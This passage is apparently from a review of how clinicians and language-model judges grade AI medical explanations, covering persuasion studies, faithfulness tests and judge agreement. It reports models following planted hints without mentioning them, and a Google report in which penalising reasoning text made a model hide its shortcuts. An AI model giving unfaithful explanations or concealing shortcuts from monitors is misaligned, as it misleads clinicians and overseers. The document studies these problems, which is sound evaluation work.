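Only 17 graders took part, however, and they were scoring information for patients, partly on its style. The specialists had helped write the questions, and there were no reference answers, so their lower scores could reflect higher expectations as well as errors they had spotted. Xu, Zhu and colleagues' study of 37 physicians found a small difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Specialists are probably somewhat harsher than other doctors, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

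Knowing how models fail may also help clinicians spot errors. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors checked GPT-3.5's explanations of why a patient's complaints fitted a diagnosis. One of the researchers, who had medical expertise, then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two of the doctors had flagged and identified 24 cases of invented symptoms, while the doctors' comments had identified 12. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because a grader can find an invented symptom by comparing the explanation with the list of complaints. The researcher had fewer explanations to read and knew that models make this kind of mistake.

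### When an explanation changes the reader's mind

An explanation can also change a doctor's opinion of the answer, and a doctor who has come to accept the answer may read the argument for it less critically. Umerenkov and colleagues tested whether explanations change doctors' opinions. They gave the three doctors 500 sets of complaints, each with the diagnosis the patient's own doctor had recorded, and asked whether the diagnosis was a reasonable hypothesis. In the first round, GPT-3.5 explained every diagnosis. In the second, the doctors judged mostly the same diagnoses without explanations.

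All three doctors accepted more diagnoses when they had an explanation, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. The doctor with the largest difference accepted 48 diagnoses only with the explanation and 7 only without it. But the round with explanations always came first, so some of the difference could come from the doctors becoming stricter over time. The diagnoses came from real records, so many of the explanations may have helped the doctors see a genuine connection. The researchers didn't include deliberately wrong diagnoses, so they couldn't test whether GPT-3.5's explanations would have led the doctors to accept those too.

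A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, separated the two cases. According to the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (a different team from Xu and Zhu's) asked 623 laypeople whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image-recognition model, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

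| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Of all the formats, written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Overall, they raised accuracy by 7.7 points, the most of any format, but only because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, people would be less accurate with written explanations than with a bare prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

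Laypeople didn't seem to respond to the quality of the text. When the AI was right, GPT-4V's text helped them more than heat maps or similar images did, and this advantage was most noticeable among explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor for correctness and informativeness. According to Xu and colleagues, the text rarely described signs that weren't there, but it often relied on ambiguous ones. For example, one harmless but irregular mole was called a melanoma partly because its two halves didn't match.

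The physicians' results look very different. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition. Overall, the AI's suggestions raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, calls the physicians' expertise a "firewall".

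The accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. Accuracy would also have stayed the same if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's mistakes.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives more support to the idea that experience protects people. The students were more likely to be "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI was correct. But this measure has a similar weakness, because someone who could never have diagnosed the difficult cases alone counts as deferential even if they ignored the AI.

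It is also unclear whether written explanations made physicians less accurate than a bare prediction would have. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for GPT-4V's text. But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) correctly notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The text did clearly help physicians know when they were right, with a correlation of 0.494 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.084 when they had no AI.

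Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. This order made a difference even for physicians. Among those who got GPT-4V's explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

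Graders may be harder to persuade than these physicians, who were trying to make a diagnosis, because a grader's job is to look for faults. But a grader who reads a model's answer and explanation before thinking about the question is at greater risk of being swayed than one who thinks about it first. The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study answered every question themselves before they graded GPT-4V's response, so they had an independent view to compare it with.

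## Does an accepted explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Even a grader who isn't swayed by fluent writing or the answer key can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose two models write identical arguments for tonic pupil, but one chose that answer because the pupil moves slowly and the other recalled a memorized answer. A careful clinician has to give both explanations the same grade.

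Researchers can distinguish the two models by changing the question. If they rewrite the case so that the pupil moves briskly, the first model should change its answer, while the second may not. Most experiments on faithfulness work this way. Researchers change only one part of the question and compare the effect on the answer with the reasons in the explanation. An explanation looks unfaithful if it cites something that doesn't affect the answer or leaves out something that does.

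### Removing the evidence for a step

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to support each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

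| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers to the full questions | 92 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| "Damage": removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| "Rescue": removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

Removing a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the written steps did not lead to the answers and that the models justified their choices afterwards.

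If a model gives the same answer after the words it quoted are removed, it didn't need those words, but it may still have used them. In one of the researchers' examples, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" in its first step, so the researchers blacked out those words. But the text still included the silver hair, the abnormal cells and, in the next sentence, the boy's several hospital stays for bacterial infections. A paediatrician would give the same diagnosis without the missing words.

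The experiment also changes the question rather than the reasoning, so it tests whether the answer depends on a quoted fact, but not whether writing the step helped the model choose. Some of the answers that changed may have done so by chance.

Removals harmed more answers than they improved for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite, because each model's rescue rate was higher than its damage rate. But ChatGPT-5's rescue rate of 31% applies only to the eight questions it first got wrong, while its damage rate of 5% applies to the other 92. An average removal therefore lost it four or five right answers and gained it two or three. Claude lost nine or ten and gained two, and Gemini lost eight and gained two or three, so accuracy fell for every model.

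A high rescue rate isn't good evidence of unfaithfulness. A model is probably less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so any disturbance can change its answer, sometimes to the right one. The difference between the two rates was also statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5.

### Hints that the explanations left out

In another experiment, the researchers added a line to the question naming one option as correct. This hint was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint".

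| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a right hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Explanations found to mention the right hint | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Runs that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations found to mention the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

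This is much stronger evidence than the removals provided. The researchers added the hint and saw that it changed most of the answers, so redundancy can't explain why the explanations don't mention it. The search could have missed a subtle mention, but it probably didn't miss many.

Hints that pointed to the correct answer matter most for judging explanations of correct answers. With these hints, each model answered 9 to 12 more questions per 100 correctly, and the search found no explanation that mentioned them. A clinician grading one of those explanations should accept it if its medical argument is sound, even though the model got the question wrong without the hint.

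The models may have left out the hint because of their instructions, not to conceal it. They were told to give two to four sentences of reasoning, which could reasonably be taken as a request for a medical argument. Claude mentioned the hint only when the hint was wrong, perhaps because it then conflicted with the findings in the case. But Claude followed the wrong hint in 80% of runs, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

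In a third test, the researchers showed each model three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different right answer. The models chose B no more than 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the options, but that omission isn't a fault, because the position had almost no effect on the answers.

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from the Reddit forum AskDocs. The researchers describe this as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians rated qualities they judged by reading, such as accuracy, completeness and logical consistency. The models' average scores for logical consistency were nearly identical, from 4.02 to 4.10 out of 5, although Claude had disclosed wrong hints far more often than the other two in the experiments. We would expect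 this if readers can't detect unfaithfulness, but the comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different questions. For the same reason, the study can't show whether physicians would have accepted the explanations that left out a hint.

### Comparing what matters with what explanations mention

Removing only the facts a model cites can't reveal an influential fact that the explanation omits, so in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested every fact in the case. They used GPT-4o to list the "concepts", such as the patient's age or vital signs, in each of 30 MedQA questions and to rewrite the question leaving out one concept at a time. They then collected 50 responses to every version from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

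Collecting 50 responses let them measure how far a removal shifted the model's choices, as well as whether one answer changed:

causal effect = Σ P_new(y) × log [P_new(y) / P_old(y)]

The sum runs over the answer options y. P_old is the share of responses choosing an option with the full question, and P_new is the share after the removal. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the first 80% of the time. The effect is about 0.38 if a removal lowers that share to 40%, but only 0.04 if the share falls to 68%.

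The second measurement is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measurements across its concepts. A score of 1 means that explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means that mentions and effects are unrelated.

| Model | Average score | 90% interval |
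| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The explanations were only somewhat informative about what affected the answers. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that the oldest model was the most faithful.

One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused fluids and meals. Claude usually chose cognitive behavioural therapy. When GPT-4o removed the statement that she was "alert and oriented" from the question, Claude preferred inpatient psychiatric care instead. Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32, yet none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of 0.07.

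Someone who read only the explanations would misunderstand what Claude was responding to. But the hidden influence was medically reasonable, because an alert patient may be less likely to need a hospital bed. So an explanation can be unfaithful even when the model's real reasons are good.

The method has the same trouble with redundant facts. Removing the statement that the woman was anorexic had an effect of only 0.04 on Claude's answers, although every explanation mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suggest that Claude could still infer the anorexia from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was fat. The small effect makes an honest mention look false and lowers the score.

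The score can also be low because removing any single fact barely changes the model's answer. Correlation ignores the overall size of the effects, so such a question still gets a score. The largest effect on GPT-4o's answer to the anorexia question was 0.04, so its score of 0.13 depends on how a set of tiny effects ranked. The method works best when one fact clearly decides the answer. For a question about which artery was blocked in a heart attack, the scan result had an effect of 1.03 on GPT-3.5's answer, all the model's explanations mentioned the scan, and it scored 0.95.

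### Why right answers can seem less faithful

Matton and colleagues didn't compare right answers with wrong ones. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did so in September 2026, using 150 MedQA questions and six models. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts it considered most important. The researchers removed each concept from the question and counted how often the answer changed:

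causal faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

The average score was 0.233, so the answer changed after fewer than a quarter of the removals. Surprisingly, the score was lower for right answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

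| Model | Same answer when asked repeatedly | Score, right answers | Score, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

A simpler explanation is that easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer. Suppose a case has four clues and any one of them is enough for the diagnosis. A model that uses and cites all four will score 0, because removing any one clue doesn't change its answer. In a harder case that requires two clues together, a model that uses and cites both will score 1, though its explanation is no more faithful than the first model's. Models also get more of the easy questions right, so their right answers will tend to score lower than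 their wrong ones even if the explanations are equally faithful.

The results by difficulty fit this account. MiniMax scored 0.035 on questions that most of the models got right and 0.382 on the hardest ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score but still interpret low scores on easy questions as a sign of shortcuts. There were only 23 hard questions, so the pattern needs confirmation.

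Chance probably also raises the scores for wrong answers. The first column of the table shows how often each model repeated its answer when the question was unchanged. OpenBioLLM did so 73% of the time, so we would expect its answer to change about 27% of the time even with nothing removed. Its overall score was 0.28, so chance could account for nearly all of it if the researchers used the same settings for both tests. Models probably change their answers most often on questions they get wrong, which would raise the scores for those questions. The paper reports no correction for this.

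The same problem affects another of its findings, that models with more consistent answers have lower scores (correlation −0.466). A model that rarely changes its answer will score low on this test however it reaches that answer. It may be relying on a stable shortcut, as Bolla and colleagues warn, but a low score doesn't show that it is.

It also isn't always clear what the researchers removed. In their worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited concepts including "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism", and the researchers count both as having caused the answer. But these are conclusions drawn from the case, and neither term appears in the printed version of it.

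All three teams suggest that future studies remove several related facts at once. If a model still chose Chediak-Higashi syndrome when the case mentioned no infections, silver hair or abnormal cells, redundancy among these facts could not explain its answer. The model would probably have recognised the question or found some other shortcut.

### The right diagnosis in the reasoning but not in the answer

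Sometimes the written reasoning and the final answer disagree, so the mismatch is visible without an experiment. In CLExEval, the study that removed clues from rare cases in steps, Ajmal M. and colleagues checked whether the reasoning for each wrong diagnosis contained the correct diagnosis. It did in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 failures and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT-o1's 100. In one case, HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning contained clues to a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but it answered with a blockage further down, in the duodenum.

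Ajmal M. and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini often considers the right diagnosis without committing to it, while HuatuoGPT-o1 more often fails to consider it. The difference may partly reflect how the models write. A model that lists many possible diseases is more likely to include the right one, and graders rated GPT-4o-mini's discussion of alternatives much higher than HuatuoGPT-o1's (0.876 compared with 0.552). Some of the percentages are also based on very few cases. GPT-4o-mini's mismatch rate was 100% when it had the full story, but it got only two of those 40 cases wrong.

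Reasoning that names a disease and then rejects it can still be faithful. A doctor who considers a stomach blockage, dismisses it for a bad reason and diagnoses a problem in the duodenum has made a mistake, but the notes may describe the doctor's thinking accurately. The reasoning clearly contradicts the answer only if it settles on one disease and the answer gives another. Searching the reasoning for a disease's name can't show whether the disease was rejected or settled on.

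These were all wrong answers, so the rates don't apply to accepted explanations of right ones. The equivalent for a right answer would be reasoning that favours one disease, followed by a correct answer naming another. Ajmal M. and colleagues didn't look for this mismatch, but a clinician could notice it by reading the explanation, because the reasoning wouldn't support the answer.

### Asking clinicians about faithfulness directly

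In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026), Yeo, Kang and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the faithfulness of explanations. The models being explained used 48 hours of intensive care measurements to predict outcomes such as death, and were not language models. The team built a tool that breaks such a model's internal activity into patterns that people can name, such as worsening kidney function. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote one short explanation from the tool's findings and another from an older method that scores how much each measurement influenced the prediction.

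Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared 50 pairs of explanations. To judge faithfulness, they decided which explanation in each pair more accurately represented the analysis behind it. This is easier than judging how a model works, because they could see both the explanation and the analysis it was supposed to describe.

The majority verdict was a tie in 42 of the 50 pairs, and each method won four. The clinicians agreed slightly less than expected by chance (kappa −0.06). They agreed barely more than chance on which explanation showed better reasoning about clinical concepts (kappa 0.04), although the majority preferred the new tool on this question in 39 pairs and the older method in 4.

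Many of the 42 majority ties must reflect disagreement among the four clinicians about which text was better, or about how small a difference counts as none. Individually, they called 45, 0, 23 and 41 ties. Because one of them never called a tie, three could agree on a tie in at most 23 pairs. In the other 19 or more, no more than two of the four called a tie.

Yeo and colleagues point out that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source, so a good explanation may not reflect the prediction model's reasoning. To test their tool's faithfulness to the prediction models, they replaced the measurements the tool had ranked as most influential and recorded how much the prediction changed, rather than relying on the clinicians.

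### Does it matter where a good argument came from?

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what people want from an explanation. On one view, an explanation is an argument, and anyone can check it on its merits, whatever produced it. A paediatrician can confirm that the boy has silver hair and abnormal white cells, and look up whether these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. If both checks succeed, the argument supports the diagnosis even if the model memorised the answer from an exam book. Doctors do something similar when they recognise a disease at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards.

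This position is convincing when the reader can check everything that matters, but less so when they have to take part of the argument on trust. When given wrong hints, the models in Afolabi and colleagues' study chose the wrong option in about three-quarters or more of the runs and still gave reasons. If a model can argue for whichever option someone suggests, the existence of an argument is little evidence for its answer, and the reader learns only from the parts they check.

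The other position is that an explanation is valuable because it helps people predict what the model will do in new cases. In its review of earlier work, *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to test this, in which people read an explanation and then try to predict the model's answer to an altered question. Claude's explanations for the woman with anorexia would fail this test. A reader would expect Claude's answer to depend on her blood pressure and not on whether she was alert, but her alertness mattered more.

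A hospital can check a model without explanations by running it on many new cases and counting the mistakes, but this only works for the kinds of cases it thinks to test. Explanations would be most useful for unusual cases that nobody has tried, where an unnoticed shortcut is also most likely to fail. Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the model's medical reasoning is good, though, since it could help people predict the model's answers perfectly while showing that the reasoning is bad.

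The first position seems right for a doctor who has one patient and time to check the facts, and a clinician's acceptance is relevant evidence in that case. The second matters more to someone deciding whether to let a model work without a doctor reading each answer. From a thousand accepted explanations, that person might learn very little about what the model would do if a patient's record contained a misleading note.

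### Training models on clinicians' approval

Developers can also use clinicians' grades to train models, which could make the written reasoning less informative. Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example of why. When a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to that text, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

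Rewarding explanations that clinicians approve of could have a similar effect. Suppose a model writes that it recognised an exam question and then looked for reasons to support the answer. A clinician grading soundness would probably mark this lower than a textbook argument for the same answer. Training on those marks would teach the model to write the textbook argument, whether or not it stopped relying on memory. Its grades would rise, but researchers would lose a true statement about how it reached its answer.

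Training on approval can still improve explanations. Ding and colleagues trained SafeMed-R1 on explanations that physicians had corrected, and such a model may well make fewer factual errors. If it reasons before it answers, practice at ruling out alternatives might also improve its answers. But higher grades after this training can't show whether the model's explanations have become more faithful. To find out, a developer would have to run separate experiments, such as adding hints to questions, and keep the results out of the training.

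## Can a language model do the grading?

A study can grade only as many explanations as its clinicians have time for. In one project with 500 questions, experts took about 62 hours on average to do work that a language model did in 52 minutes for 80 cents. Researchers therefore increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. How closely its grades match a clinician's depends largely on what it is given to compare the explanation with.

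### With and without an expert's explanation

The simplest method is to give a language model the question, the correct answer and the explanation, and ask it for a score. The model then has to grade the explanation against its own medical knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't include the fact that an Argyll Robertson pupil also produces light-near dissociation, the model won't detect that an explanation fails to rule that diagnosis out.

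In the other method, an expert writes a reference explanation as a list of steps, and the judge decides for each step whether the model's explanation supports it. This replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones, but an expert has to write the steps for every question.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, compared the two methods on MedThink-Bench. They picked 500 questions that require several steps of reasoning from ten public question sets. Two physicians annotated each question with the steps leading to the answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. The score for one explanation is:

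score = (expert steps that the explanation supports) / (all expert steps for the question)

An explanation that supports four of five steps scores 0.8, and a model's overall score is its average across the 500 questions. The judge compares each step with the whole explanation, so the model can make its points in any order. In the version without a reference, the judge estimates how many steps the question needs and then counts how many the explanation contains.

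Twelve models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations. Medical experts graded them, and so did GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using each method.

| | Experts | Judge with expert steps | Judge without expert steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest and highest average score of the 12 models | 0.453 and 0.759 | 0.482 and 0.769 | 0.823 and 0.907 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
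| Match with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without the expert steps, GPT-4o-mini gave every model a high score, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking.

Some of the improvement may come from the study's design. One passage of the paper describes the experts deciding for themselves which steps are necessary, while another describes them checking for steps already written down. If they used the written steps, the experts and the judge were working from the same list, which would make them agree more than independent graders would.

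### Where the step-by-step judge went wrong

Zhou and colleagues also treated the experts' verdicts as correct and counted the judge's errors. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed, and it averaged 0.849. Recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed, and it averaged 0.839. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

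It averaged 0.843 across the twelve models.

The team describes one error of each kind. In the false positive, Qwen3-32B tried a line of reasoning and later rejected it, but the judge gave credit as if the model had kept it. In the false negative, the judge lowered the score because it treated key information as missing, while the experts found the essential elements in the text. The judge misread the text in both cases, so a stronger judge might avoid these errors.

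An F1 of 0.843 is less impressive than it sounds, because F1 does not count missing steps that the judge correctly identifies. The experts found about 76% of the required steps in MedGemma-27B's explanations, so a judge that said "yes" to every step would have scored about 0.86 on them. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.911. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini credited MedGemma with roughly a third of the steps that the experts considered missing, and Med42-70B, the weakest model, with about a sixth.

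The formula only awards points, so it doesn't penalise false statements. MedGemma had the best reasoning score of the twelve models but chose the right answer only 38.4% of the time, while o3 was right 69.2% of the time. MedGemma also ranked first on the experts' scores, so the judge didn't cause its high ranking.

### Failures that judges passed

In their CLExEval study of rare cases, Ajmal M. and colleagues tested four models as judges, using only poor outputs. They collected 142 instances in which human graders had given a model's output 0 or 0.25 out of 1 on some part of the rubric. Each judge got the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

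| Judge | Failures it scored | Failures it passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 141 | 80 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 (100%) |

HuatuoGPT-o1, the only medical model among them, passed everything it graded. In one case, a model diagnosed a blockage in the duodenum when the blockage was actually at the outlet of the stomach. Automated judges gave the diagnosis full marks, while the human experts gave it zero.

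Ajmal M. and colleagues call these figures "hallucination approval rates", but the 142 failures include low scores on any part of the rubric, and many of them may not involve anything invented. The rates for separate parts are more informative. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning (whether the model being graded properly considered other diagnoses).

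GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in MedThink-Bench, and the split between its results on diagnoses and on discussions of alternatives helps reconcile the two studies. Checking a diagnosis against the correct one is a narrow task with a reference, much like checking for one expert step, and the error rates are similar. The judge had no reference for a good discussion of alternatives, and it passed almost all of them. This result is more worrying for explanations of correct answers, because the diagnosis is already right and a neglected alternative is a typical fault.

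The test contained no good outputs, so we can't tell from it whether a judge that failed more of them was more perceptive or just harsher. The judges were also weak by current standards. Three had about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and judges of that size have been lenient in other work too. When Zhou and colleagues had ten models grade the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B, the larger judges' scores averaged 0.522 to 0.553, while those of three small Llama models averaged 0.704 to 0.891.

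### Stronger judges

The largest test of stronger judges used GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, the paper that introduced it, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score the responses using the rubrics from the original studies. A judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the 0-to-5 scale used for two of the tasks, or within 10% of the full scale on the others.

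| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best of the three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning about a case, scored with R-IDEA | 77% | Claude, 82% |
| Diagnoses in a hospital emergency department | 88% | Claude, 91% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, scored with a 19-point rubric | 67% | Gemini, 68% |
| Diagnoses in difficult published cases | 92% | GPT-5, 87% |
| Decisions about what to do next for a patient | 95% | Claude, 84% |

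The best judge reached the physicians' level on three of the five tasks, including the two that come closest to grading an explanation. But the best judge was chosen separately for each task, after the results were known. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, while Claude gave 57%. A team that chose Claude would have reported much worse reasoning from the same responses. It couldn't have fixed this by raising all of Claude's scores, because Claude was the most lenient of the three on the emergency cases.

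The comparison with physicians also slightly favours the judges. The paper compares each judge with a final or average physician score where one exists, but it compares physicians with one another, and a grader usually agrees better with a group than with one colleague. Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem in their German study by comparing both judges and physicians with a majority of physicians. The kappa between each physician and the majority of the other nine was 0.709, and the best of the nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to that with 0.694. It would have appeared to beat the physicians if the benchmark had been the kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B scored only 0.444 and 0.327. All the judges in that study were marking short answers as correct or incorrect with a reference answer available, which is easier than grading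 an explanation.

Borgohain and Mariathas report similar results for HealthBench. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria that a response met and one for criteria it didn't meet, so it penalises a judge that passes everything. Physicians passed about 77% of responses in these data, so a judge that always said "met" would get an ordinary F1 of 0.87 but a macro F1 of only 0.44. MedThink-Bench's 0.843 measures something different, so the 0.709 is not a worse result.

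### Panels of judges

Some researchers average several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade ten models on patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists had reviewed 300 of the patients' records and scored one model's output for each. A separate human panel rescored 30 of those outputs.

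On the quality of the clinical reasoning, the model panel had a kappa of 0.40 with the specialists, and the second human panel had 0.31. Neither figure is high. Neither panel saw the patient's records, and the model panel also didn't see the specialists' reasoning. Without the records, a grader can check whether an argument is coherent and fits the reference diagnosis, but can't tell whether the laboratory result it cites is real.

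Bedi and colleagues, whom Borgohain and Mariathas cite, found a similar small advantage. Their panel of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

Other studies are less favourable. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them without giving the size of the differences. Shi and colleagues found that ratings of real cases by more than 400 physicians at several centres differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges improved agreement only slightly. Combining judges also helped little in the German study, where the best panel of five had a kappa 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

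Averaging several models' grades can't remove an error they all share. Afrasyab had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, a Gemini model and Grok grade the 50 replies to shortened messages that two clinicians had also graded. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who accepted 52% of the replies. GPT-5.5 accepted about 84%. But whether the models seem lenient depends partly on which clinician sets the standard. Compared with the more lenient clinician, who accepted 70%, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous, and Grok was slightly strict.

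### Differences between criteria

Bokov and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to grade models' second opinions on difficult cases, scoring each criterion from 0 to 3. They first tuned its instructions to match six physicians' scores. On a small set of cases kept out of the tuning, its average error was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual grounding and 0.89 for the coherence of the reasoning.

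For the quality of the final conclusion, the judge's average error was 1.67. Always giving a score of 1.5 would have produced a smaller error, because that score is never more than 1.5 points from the physician's. The published error seems to include a penalty for when the judge gave no number, which could account for some of the error. The team then used the judge on 3,040 reports by eight models and found that 62.8% of its scores for the conclusion were 0 or 1. They interpret this as the models' main weakness, but the low scores could just as well be due to the judge's errors, since it matched physicians worst on this criterion.

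### Do judges favour their own work?

A model acting as a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. In the German study, four of five judges marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. In CLExEval, HuatuoGPT-o1 and GPT-4o-mini also scored their own explanations higher than other judges did, by 0.096 and 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1.

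But both comparisons mix favouritism with general leniency. HuatuoGPT-o1 gave a passing mark to every failing explanation it scored, so it would rate its own work higher than other judges did even if it didn't favour that work. To isolate favouritism, researchers would have to check whether a judge is more lenient with its own text than with everyone else's.

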